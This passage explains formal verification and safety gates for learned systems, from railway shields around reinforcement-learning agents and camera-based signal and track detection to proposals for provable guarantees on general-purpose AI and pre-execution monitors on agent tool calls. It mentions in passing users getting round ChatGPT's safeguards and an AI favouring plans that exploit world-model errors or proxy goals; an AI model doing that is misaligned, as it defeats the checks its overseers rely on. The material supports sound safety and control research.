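This gives exactly the same output, but there are now two units that can each be on or off. The program ReluSplitter rewrites networks along these lines to make them harder to verify without changing what they compute. In the 2026 competition, the two best tools decided all 120 cases, which included rewritten ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT, which had decided every original ACAS Xu case, decided 78 per cent of them.

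Ordinary training adjusts a network until it gives the right answers on examples. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's output for a small region around each example, and adjusts the network until even the worst value within those bounds gives the right answer. Simple bounds are fairly tight for the resulting network.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. Four of them sort small photographs into ten classes. Each colour value in a photograph runs from 0 to 255, and the researchers trained each network to withstand changes of up to 2 or up to 8 in every value. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 photographs per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each:

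| Network | Permitted change | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for larger changes made the networks easier to verify, with far fewer photographs left undecided, but they made many more mistakes. For small changes, the wider network was slightly more accurate and harder to verify. Even the best of the four networks had a guarantee for only two thirds of the photographs, and a railway would not accept an interlocking proved safe for only that share of its routes.

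The results are better for small closed loops, because training can produce the invariant as well as the controller. A Lyapunov function *V* assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the controller must make this number fall at every step. The two-unit network from earlier works as a Lyapunov function for the vehicle in its lane. Its output is the size of *x* without the sign, written |*x*|. The controller halves *x*, so:

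*V*(next state) = |*x*|/2 < |*x*| = *V*(*x*), for every *x* other than 0

It follows that a vehicle that starts within 1 of the middle always stays within 1. Checking a single step was enough to prove this, whereas following the loop forwards had given a bound of 58 after ten seconds. The statement "*V* is at most 1" is an inductive invariant. The Danish team wrote its helper properties by hand, but here a second network learns *V* while the first learns to steer, and a verifier then checks both networks together. If *V* is learned badly, the proof fails, but an unsafe controller still cannot pass.

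The 2026 competition included a pair like this for a simulated drone with six state variables. Each of the 80 cases covered the states between two values of *V*. Two tools decided every case, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, and no other tool proved any. Another set used safety certificates, or barrier functions. A certificate is a network that marks some states as acceptable. The verifier must show that every acceptable state is safe and that the controller never leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. Of 12 certificates for systems with two to six state variables, six passed and six failed. The designers supplied certificates from both before and after fine-tuning, so the six that passed may well be the fine-tuned ones.

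These proofs depend on a model of the physical system, just as railway proofs depend on assumptions about trains. In the drone example, a small network replaces the equations of motion, so the proof doesn't cover any difference between that network and a real drone. The systems also have few state variables, whereas a controller that works from a camera receives thousands of pixel values. One problem in the competition, about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, avoids this by using a second network to generate the camera image. That network takes the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene, so the combined network has only four inputs. Several tools decided all 60 cases, and 59 of the properties held. These results cover only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

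## Learned train control and signal recognition behind a verified check

Properties of a neural network are especially hard to prove when its input is a camera image. Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving the network unproved and placing a small verified component between it and the railway to block the network's unsafe decisions. Railways have long worked this way. A signaller may request any route at any time, even by mistake, but the interlocking clears the signal only if the route is safe. In many control centres, traffic-supervision software now makes most of these requests. An error in that software can delay trains, but it cannot make them collide as long as the interlocking works.

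Suppose a railway replaced this software with a neural network trained to reduce delays. In Eriksson's layout, the network requests the route from signal 21 to signal 31 while a train is standing on track 1. The input tc1 is false, so signal 21 stays red, and nobody has to prove anything about the network to guarantee this. The Danish proofs would already cover this network, because in their model any route can be requested at any time.

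Driverless metros divide driving in a similar way. As ter Beek and colleagues explain, automatic train operation accelerates, brakes and stops at stations, while separate protection software, like the formally verified software on Paris line 14, intervenes if there is a risk of collision.

### When a gate is enough

An interlocking can safely take requests from an unreliable source because three conditions hold:

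- **Its information is correct.** The interlocking gets the state of the railway from track and point detectors, not from the software that requests the route. A faulty request cannot change what the detectors report.
- **Its rules are complete.** They cover every way in which granting a request could lead to the accidents that the interlocking is meant to prevent.
- **It can always refuse.** If a request is unsafe, the signal stays red and the train stops, which is a safe state.

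The guarantee fails if any of these conditions fails. The wiring error at Bahanaga Bazar violated the first condition, and the ten ACAS Xu properties did not meet the second. An aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air, so a gate that only rejected bad advice would not keep it safe.

Even a perfect check does not guarantee a useful service. A badly trained neural network could bring two trains face to face, each waiting for track that the other occupies. The interlocking would prevent a collision by keeping both signals red, but neither train could go forward until someone sent one back.

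### How a shield works

AI researchers call a gate around a learned controller a shield. They developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total. A designer can reduce the reward when an accident happens, but this discourages accidents without ruling them out. The agent may also have to cause some accidents during training before it learns to avoid them.

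Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield that works during training and use. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to earlier shields for conventional systems and to a theory from the 1980s in which a high-level controller can disable some of a lower-level controller's actions.

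To compute a shield, researchers need a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings, but they do not need to know how the agent makes its decisions. A small example shows the method. A train is approaching an obstruction, with *d* free track sections ahead of it. Its speed *v* is 0, 1, 2 or 3 sections per step. At each step, the controller can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and the train then moves at the new speed. The computation works backwards from the collision:

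1. Mark every state in which all actions cause an immediate collision. At speed 3, the train still moves two sections if it brakes, so it is too late if *d* is 0 or 1. At speed 2, it is too late if *d* is 0.
2. Mark every state in which all actions lead to a collision or to a marked state. At speed 3 with *d* = 2, braking leads to speed 2 with *d* = 0, which is already marked.
3. Repeat until there are no new states to mark. In this example, there are none after the second step.

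The unmarked states are those in which:

*d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2

The shield allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked state. Suppose the train is moving at speed 2 with four free sections ahead. It may keep its speed, which leaves two free sections, but it may not accelerate, because it would then be at speed 3 with one free section left and could not brake in time to avoid a collision.

From every unmarked state, at least one action leads to another unmarked state, so a train that starts in an unmarked state can always remain in unmarked states. The formula for *d* is therefore an inductive invariant like those in the interlocking proofs, except that the agent alone might break it, so the shield enforces it by blocking the actions that would.

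If wind or other vehicles also affect what happens, the computation assumes the worst case at every step. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states. They also explain the limits of the guarantee, which match the conditions for an interlocking. If no safe action exists, computing a shield requires relaxing the safety rule. If the system enters a marked state anyway, the shield can only fall back on an action such as braking or landing. The basic method also assumes that the shield receives the exact state of its surroundings, and it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In the train example, if the obstruction is two sections closer than the shield's information indicates, the shield may let the train run into it.

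### Shields that allow some risk

Forbidding all risk can make a system useless, so some shields only limit the probability of an accident. Könighofer and colleagues show with a small example that such a limit may be misleading. An agent makes four decisions. Action A is harmless, while action B has a 10 per cent probability of causing an accident. The limit on the combined risk of all four decisions is also 10 per cent.

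Before each decision, the shield checks whether the agent could stay within the limit by acting as safely as possible from then on. Choosing B once and A afterwards carries a risk of exactly 10 per cent, so the shield allows B every time. An agent that chooses B four times has a total risk of:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A shield that keeps count of past risks avoids this, but it is harder to compute and tends to restrict the agent more.

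The same researchers simulated a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting a building. In each grid cell, the wind has a 5 per cent chance of blowing the drone off course. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With a shield that allowed no risk, it flew all the way round the building and ended with a lower reward. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it earned a higher reward than in either of the other cases.

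### Shields on a simulated motorway

*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes tests of shields on agents that drive a car on a three-lane motorway. Fabian Vu of the University of Düsseldorf (not the Vu who verified the Danish interlockings) ran the first tests with Dunkelau and Leuschel. Once per second, the agent chooses to keep its speed, speed up, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. A run lasts 60 seconds unless the car crashes first.

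The researchers wrote the first shield by hand as conditions in a B model. It forbids the agent to speed up when another vehicle is less than 40 metres ahead, or to keep its speed when one is less than 30 metres ahead. It also forbids lane changes when a vehicle in the next lane is too close. Before each decision, the ProB tool works out which actions the conditions allow, and the agent chooses among them.

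Vu later trained new agents and tested them with both this shield and a stricter one. The table gives the share of runs without a collision:

| Tests | Agent | No shield | First shield | Stricter shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard rewards | 45.4% | 91.8% | – |
| First | Higher penalty for collisions | 78.5% | 97.4% | – |
| Later | Standard rewards | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Later | Higher penalty for collisions | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
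| Later | Rewarded for collisions | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

In the first tests, the researchers simulated 1,000 runs for each setting. They examined the collisions that still happened when the agent with the higher penalty drove behind the shield. Almost all happened because the vehicle in front was driving slower than 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the lowest speed the agent's settings allowed. The agent chose to slow down but could not slow down enough, and the shield had no safe state to fall back on. In one other run, the car and another vehicle moved into the middle lane from opposite sides at the same time, a situation the rules did not cover.

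For the later tests, Vu let the agents slow to a standstill and adjusted their rewards. These changes alone made the agents much safer, so the shields account for only part of the improvement since the first tests. The stricter shield, which Leuschel wrote, replaces the fixed distances with a formula from a method called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The smallest safe distance is:

*D* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

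If the result is negative, *D* is zero. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at rate *c*, while the car behind accelerates at rate *a* for a reaction time ρ and then brakes at rate *b*. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 25 metres per second and the one in front at 20, the reaction time is one second, and all three rates are 5 metres per second squared. Then:

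*D* = 25 + 2.5 + 90 − 40 = 77.5 metres

The first shield would let the agent accelerate with just 40 metres of space.

To compare the shields properly, Vu trained an agent that earned points for speeding, changing lanes and crashing. It crashed in about three quarters of its runs behind the first shield and in 1.3 per cent behind the stricter one. Most of the remaining crashes happened at top speed, when the car needed more distance to stop than it could detect ahead. A car travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 160 metres to stop. The safe-distance rule cannot account for a vehicle the car has not yet detected.

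After 1,000 one-minute runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one collision every five and a half hours of driving (at 95 per cent confidence). Vu presents the stricter shield as preliminary and does not claim to have proved it safe.

The shields did little harm to performance in these tests. With standard rewards, the stricter shield lowered the average speed from 21.0 to 20.8 metres per second. The average distance per run rose from 1,219 to 1,246 metres because fewer runs ended in a crash.

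### Reading signals in a shunting yard

The motorway simulation gave the shield the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. A train that reads signals by camera has to get its information from a neural network, which can be wrong. The German research project KI-LOK studied this case. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstrator in which a train drives itself through a small shunting yard. Hitachi provided the case study and some of the video footage.

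The researchers had already written a formal B model of the yard and the train's steering, and verified the steering on the assumption that the train always recognises signals correctly. They then connected a real image-recognition network, YOLOv8, which they had trained further to recognise two signals: "stop" and "permission to move". Each step of the simulation works as follows:

1. The program takes the train's position and the state of the signals from the B model and randomly picks a matching video image.
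2. The network looks for a signal in the image. If it detects one, rightly or wrongly, the program passes the result to the B model.
3. With a probability of 25 per cent, something in the yard changes, such as a signal. Otherwise the train moves forward and its controller updates how far it may go.

The researchers tested two checks on the network. The first, the shield, uses a map of the yard. It ignores signals detected where the map shows none, and if the network detects no signal where the map shows one, it stops the train in front of that signal. The second, an image checker, uses conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as contours, in the part of the image where the network detected a signal. It rejects the detection if those features are missing. The image checker is small and has no learned parts, so engineers could certify it by ordinary methods.

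Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of checks. They also tested a version in which the image checker examined only permission signals, so that it could never reject a stop signal. A run counts as safe if it never reaches a situation in which an accident might happen:

| Shield | Image checker | Average distance | Safe runs | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
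| Off | Off | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | – |
| Off | Permission signals only | 6.1 | 100% | 500 | – |
| Off | All signals | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| On | Off | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| On | Permission signals only | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| On | All signals | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

Without either check, every run was safe, but only because the train hardly moved. The network often detected stop signals that did not exist, and the train stopped at the first one. It never got far enough to detect a real signal correctly, so the researchers measured distance as well as safety.

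The shield solved this problem by ignoring signals that were not on the map. The train now travelled almost 40 times as far, but 86 of the 500 runs became unsafe. Adding the image checker for all signals raised the number of unsafe runs to 185, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The checker also reduced the number of correct detections by more than three quarters, although the distance travelled fell by only about an eighth.

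### Why the extra check made the train less safe

The image checker can only remove detections. If it removes a stop signal that does not exist, the train can continue as it should. If it removes a real one, the train may pass a signal at stop. Gruteser and colleagues replayed unsafe runs and found that the checker was rejecting many correctly detected stop signals. Normally the shield should catch this, because it stops the train when a signal on the map is missing from the detections. But it failed when a signal changed from permission to stop as the train approached:

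| Moment | The signal shows | The network detects | The image checker | The train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permission | permission | accepts the detection | may pass the signal |
| 2 | stop | stop | wrongly rejects the detection | may still pass the signal |
| 3 | stop | – | – | passes the signal at stop |

At moment 2, the network was right. Without the image checker, the train would have stopped. The shield did not intervene because the train had already detected a signal at that position.

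The version that examined only permission signals avoided these rejections. With the shield in place, 80.4 per cent of its runs were safe, compared with 82.8 per cent without any image checker. With 500 runs each, this difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether this version affected safety.

An interlocking avoids the problem at moment 2 because its permissions depend on current information. In KI-LOK, the permission stayed valid after the signal had changed. The shield's map independently gave each signal's location, but information about what the signal showed came only from the network.

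One possible remedy is to cancel a permission unless each new image confirms it. A rejected detection would then stop the train instead of letting it continue, but the train would also stop more often without need. Suppose the checks confirm a real permission signal in 90 per cent of images, and the train needs ten confirmations in a row before it reaches the signal. If errors in different images are independent, it gets there without an unnecessary stop in only:

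0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases

Designers could let the train ignore a few missing confirmations, but an outdated permission would then last longer. Alternatively, the interlocking could send its permission to the train by radio, as on the new Danish lines. The train would then not need to recognise signals, though it would still need to detect obstacles.

The percentages are not estimates for real trains. The program picked images at random from videos, so successive images did not come from one continuous journey. It also placed every detected signal at a fixed distance ahead of the train, because the network did not estimate distance. Signals probably changed much more often than in a real yard. Gruteser and colleagues built the demonstrator to find weaknesses early, and it showed that two sensible checks can work badly together.

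### Checking a path instead of finding it

CLEARSY designed a different kind of check in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents the resulting prototype, which uses cameras to determine how much free track lies ahead of a train. Like KI-LOK's image checker, the prototype uses certified control, an idea Henon takes from a 2021 article by Daniel Jackson and others at MIT. In certified control, the learned component has to give its answer in a form that a simpler program can check.

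The prototype has two parts. A neural network receives an image from one camera and marks the path of the free track. A safety controller, which contains no learned parts, then checks this path using a second camera:

1. It looks for the edges of two rails along the path in the second camera's image.
2. It checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, the standard track gauge, and that the curves and slopes are possible for a railway.
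3. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and reports this as free track. If any check fails, it reports zero.

The network proposes where the track is, so the controller can check that location without searching the whole image. This makes the controller simple enough to verify. RATP also relied on checking being simpler than finding when it used a small program to check proofs found by a complicated solver.

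The researchers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90 per cent accuracy. That would be far too low if safety depended on the network, but according to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety depends only on the controller. The quality of the service still depends on the network, because whenever it proposes a path that does not follow the rails, the controller reports no free track and the train has to brake.

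This design has an advantage over KI-LOK's image checker. The controller needs positive evidence before it lets the train continue, so a missed detection makes the train stop. If fog hides the rails from both cameras, the controller reports zero.

### What the proof covers and what it assumes

The main safety property, called P1, is that the reported distance is always shorter than the actual free track. Henon derives it from four others:

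- A path that passes the controller's checks really is free track.
- The formulas for calculating the distance are correct.
- The program implements these formulas correctly.
- The computer executes the program correctly.

*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes a controller developed with the B method and run on a computer designed for safety-critical use. The B method can prove that the program implements its specification, and mathematicians can check the formulas. But no proof about a program can establish that a path which passes the checks is free track, because that depends on the physical world. Lecomte describes the work as ongoing and does not address full certification.

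Henon argues that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of a train. This environment assumption could fail, for example, on a line with two tracks, because the neighbouring track has the same geometry. If the network marked that track by mistake, the controller would find two real rails the right distance apart and could report several hundred metres of free track while another train stood directly ahead. Henon mentions that lines with several tracks need additional attention.

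Requiring the path to begin under the train would exclude the neighbouring track, but not the wrong branch at a set of points. Suppose the left branch is free for 600 metres, while a train stands 200 metres away on the right branch. The points are set to the right, but the network marks the left branch. Both paths begin under the train and have valid geometry, so the controller could report 600 metres. To rule this out, the controller would need the position of the points, either from the interlocking or from the image.

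The controller's check for rails would also miss a low, narrow object between them, because both rails would still be visible. Whether the object matters depends on what it is.

Distance causes a further problem. In a simple camera, the width of the track in the image is:

width in pixels = *f* × 1.435/*z*

Here *z* is the distance in metres and *f* is a constant that depends on the lens and the sensor. Suppose *f* is 1,000. At 20 metres, the rails are 72 pixels apart. A train travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 390 metres to stop, and at that distance the rails are only 3.7 pixels apart. If the controller calculated distance from this width and measured one pixel too few, it would place the end of the path about 535 metres away and violate P1. Henon acknowledges that the prototype is inaccurate at long distances because its cameras have no zoom, and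 says a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) announced that the UIC would publish a method and a recommendation based on the study. CLEARSY (2026) describes a different kind of system for an actual light rail shuttle called Ecotrain. A radar scans a section of track and compares the result with a reference image of the empty track, and the system then signals to approaching trains whether the section is free. The company's description does not mention a neural network.

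### What standards and authorities require

No European railway standard yet explains how to show that a learned component is safe. CENELEC still advises against machine learning at SIL 1 to 4 because no mature, widely accepted standards exist for verifying such systems. It circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 for comment in April 2026 and has scheduled its publication for April 2027. The amendment will add guidance on AI tools used in software development, including generative AI, and on uses of AI that do not affect safety.

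These rules make a verified gate attractive. At Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, EN 50716 makes no recommendation for or against machine learning. If an assessor agrees that safety depends only on the gate, engineers can develop the gate as conventional SIL 4 software and treat the network as a component without a safety function. They would have to show that the gate protects against every dangerous output of the network, including a valid path along the wrong track.

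*Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion paper by the French railway safety authority EPSF, discusses what EPSF would need before authorising such a system. EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and wants to start a discussion with people who have it. At the time, French rules contained no requirements specific to machine learning, so the general ones applied. Under European law, a technical function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident should fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. For a less severe but still critical accident, the limit is once in 10⁷ hours. An applicant may use a less strict target after showing that the target maintains the country's existing level of safety.

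EPSF applies these limits to the system as a whole, so a network may make more errors if other components catch them. Let *e* be the rate of dangerous errors by the network and *m* the share of them that the check misses. The requirement is then:

*e* × *m* ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the check must miss no more than one in a million of these errors. Testing the check on ordinary images is not enough to show this, because *m* applies only to images on which the network fails. Glare or dirt that causes the network to fail may also cause the check to fail if it examines the same image.

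EPSF also wants the learned part of the system to be certifiable, reproducible and auditable. After an incident, investigators need to reproduce and audit the system's behaviour to find out why it acted as it did. French operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year, and EPSF relies on analysing them to keep the railway safe. EPSF also warns that training data can go out of date. A network trained on today's signals might not recognise a new design, whereas an interlocking's rules stay valid until somebody changes the track or the equipment.

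Other regulators are only starting to define their role. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it is preparing for possible new duties on AI in rail under the European Union's AI Act.

### Driverless trains on main lines

Driverless metros such as Paris line 14 have run for decades without learned components for recognising signals or obstacles. The operator can largely keep people and vehicles off the track, and the train receives its permission to move electronically. On an open main line, the driver also watches for obstacles and often reads signals beside the track. A driverless train has to do both itself, and researchers are turning to neural networks for this.

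In 2026, part of this work still consisted of building and testing training tools. *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes software that turns labelled sensor data into trained networks for automated trains. The researchers further trained an existing object detector, Faster R-CNN, on two public collections of railway data, one of them from a test centre in Görlitz, Germany. They linked the training to operational scenarios so that engineers can trace which situations the data are meant to cover. This helps with EPSF's demand for sound training, but it does not provide the evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A main-line operator would still need either that evidence or a check that keeps the train safe when the detector is wrong.

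## Proposals for formal guarantees on general-purpose AI

An interlocking can guard against a faulty request because engineers know which accidents it has to prevent. A general-purpose AI system writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, and nobody has a complete list of the ways its outputs could do harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) still propose to seek formal guarantees for such systems. The group of 17 includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped prove the ACAS Xu properties. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence that a system is safe. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of release.

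### Three parts of a guarantee

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the risk. For an AI system *A*, a world model *M* and a tolerated risk δ, the guarantee has the form:

P_*M*(*A* violates the specification) ≤ δ

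The subscript means that the probability is the one *M* gives, which may differ from the real one. An interlocking proof is the case where δ is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over. All four have railway counterparts:

| Part of the proposal | Railway counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
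| World model | Track plan and environment assumptions | Trains stop at closed signals |
| Safety specification | Safety properties or signalling principles | Points do not move under a train |
| Verifier | Solver and proof checker | RATP's check of every line in a proof log |
| Monitor and backup | Fail-safe equipment | A signal stays red if an input goes dead |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three main parts on a scale. The verifier's scale runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and strong guarantees need at least level 8. The specification's scale runs from 0 to 7, where level 7 encodes everything humans might want in every context. An interlocking proof would reach about level 9 for its verifier but only level 3 for its specification, which covers "limited safety properties" written by hand. Railways got useful guarantees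 by specifying limited properties and proving them thoroughly. How much more a specification can cover and still be proved remains an open question.

### Modelling people and living things

One example in the proposal is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that precisely predicting what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Dickson adds that even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting state that nobody can collect.

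A safety proof needs less than this objection requires. The Danish railway model lets trains move at any time, without predicting when they will, and the proof shows that no order of movements leads to a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, with a set of possible behaviours that the verifier must cover in full.

But this works only if the system can stay safe whatever people do. Suppose an AI answers questions, and the model allows readers to do anything with the answers. Somebody could misuse almost any answer, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them. To let useful answers through, the model must exclude some behaviour, and somebody must justify the exclusion. The Danish team also excluded some behaviour when it assumed that trains obey closed signals, but it could justify the assumption because an onboard computer applies the brakes.

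A second reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. That requires accurate prediction, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because the AI's predictions may exist only in weights that nobody can read, while the proposal needs a model that people can inspect. The guarantee also has to hold for every action, whereas a harmful plan has to work only once, in circumstances the AI has chosen.

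The best reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The New York book of assumptions supports this, since writing down what the proof needed exposed a gap between what drivers see and what the track detects. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, answers in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly on asking what could go wrong. In New York, specialists in subjects such as wheel-rail contact could judge each assumption, but it is hard to say who could judge an assumption about how millions of people will use an AI's advice.

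### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use something easier to measure instead, but a system that optimises hard for a substitute tends to find the cases where that substitute differs from the real goal. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, but a rule against false images would let it through.

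Proponents respond by proposing to start with narrow tasks, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay complained that he had ignored these modest proposals and attacked an extreme version. The complaint is partly fair, but the paper contains both kinds of proposal, since its screening example aims to bound the risk of harmful use in general.

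The modest version is easy to write down. If *L* is a list of forbidden sequences, the requirement is:

for every sequence *s*: makes(*s*) → *s* is not in *L*

A proof of this property would concern the machine's software and would not require simulating the human body, so ordinary verification methods could probably handle it. But it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from *L*, just as a proof about an interlocking's program does not cover a set of points missing from a station's table. Biologists would have to keep the list complete, and they may not be able to do so for newly designed pathogens.

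Restricting AI to narrow tasks therefore meets the objection by giving up generality. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. It recommends simpler, more specialised systems for many safety-critical uses. This approach would suit a railway, but it does not help with the general-purpose systems that people already use for other tasks.

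### When the world departs from the model

A proof about the wrong model can be worse than no proof if people rely on it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues against Dalrymple and colleagues that an AI's behaviour may pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model is wrong in a way that more data will not correct. Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

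Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the chance of model error. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the AI safe in the model for *n* steps. The probability that the AI stays safe in reality is then at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The mathematics is sound, but a useful guarantee requires a very small ε. If an AI acts once per second and ε is one in a million, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding an accident is 92 per cent after a day and 7 per cent after 30 days. The real probability may be higher, because a model error need not cause an accident. Guaranteeing the railway limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours this way would require ε to be below about one in 3.6 trillion.

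The formula also does not supply ε. Engineers could estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with ordinary events, but the bound depends on the error rate for the actions the AI selects. An AI that searches for plans with excellent predicted results may favour plans for which the model's predictions are wrong, which would make the estimate much too low.

Monitoring offers some protection if the monitor detects the error in time and the backup can still reach a safe state. A railway controller can do that by stopping the train, but a backup for an AI system cannot undo the leak of a password.

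Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that language models are far too large to verify. Even a small one has billions of weights, many times more than the image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, describes getting round this by extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, writing it as a program and proving the program correct. His example is a network that adds numbers. It is unclear whether this would work for a language model, which may not contain a short algorithm to extract. The proposal also allows the more practical alternative of leaving the model unverified and checking its outputs.

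### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple, with a plan to build tools for modelling and proof, train AI systems to use them, and then demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on these applications.

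The plan has since changed a great deal. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the competition to train specialised AI. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the agency's help. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the tools.

The programme then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann gives a further reason for the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. The original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. The programme ends in late 2027.

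According to the website of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, eight new projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In late 2026, the agency was still building and testing its tools and had not announced a physical system that runs under the kind of guarantee it first set out to demonstrate.

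ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics, but the programme has moved to the area where the critics' objections are weakest. Software's behaviour is much easier to model than a power grid's or a patient's, and "no outsider can read this key" is easier to define than "no harm".

### Checking an agent's actions before they run

Other researchers have applied the same idea to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as a program that cancels an airline booking. Each call is a definite event with a name and inputs, so a gate can check it before it runs, as an interlocking checks a route request.

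He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine such a gate with a proof about the agent's plan. Their airline example includes the rule that an agent must check that no flight in a booking has already taken place before cancelling it. As a formula, it reads:

for every call *c* to Cancel: there is an earlier call *c′* to No-Flown such that booking(*c′*) = booking(*c*) ∧ result(*c′*) = true

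Another rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier look-up of the same booking. A language model drafts these formulas from the company's written policy, and people correct and complete them. The airline needed 24 formulas and a retailer needed 33, and each set took a few hours of work.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking, which the airline allows within 24 hours of purchase. The system works as follows:

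1. **Plan.** The agent writes a plan as a small program. It looks up the booking, calculates its age *h* in hours, and cancels if *h* ≤ 24 or refuses if *h* > 24.
2. **Proof.** Dafny checks every path through the plan. The two conditions cover all values of *h*, so the plan cannot get stuck. (With *h* < 24 and *h* > 24, it would get stuck at exactly 24.) But one path cancels the booking without calling No-Flown, so the proof fails.
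3. **Repair.** The agent receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. If it never succeeds, it continues with the best plan it has.
4. **Monitor.** The agent may depart from its plan. Before every call, a monitor therefore adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and evaluates the formulas. If one would be false, it blocks the call, and the agent consults the plan for another way forward.

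He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Number | Completed without any gate | Completed without any gate or violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
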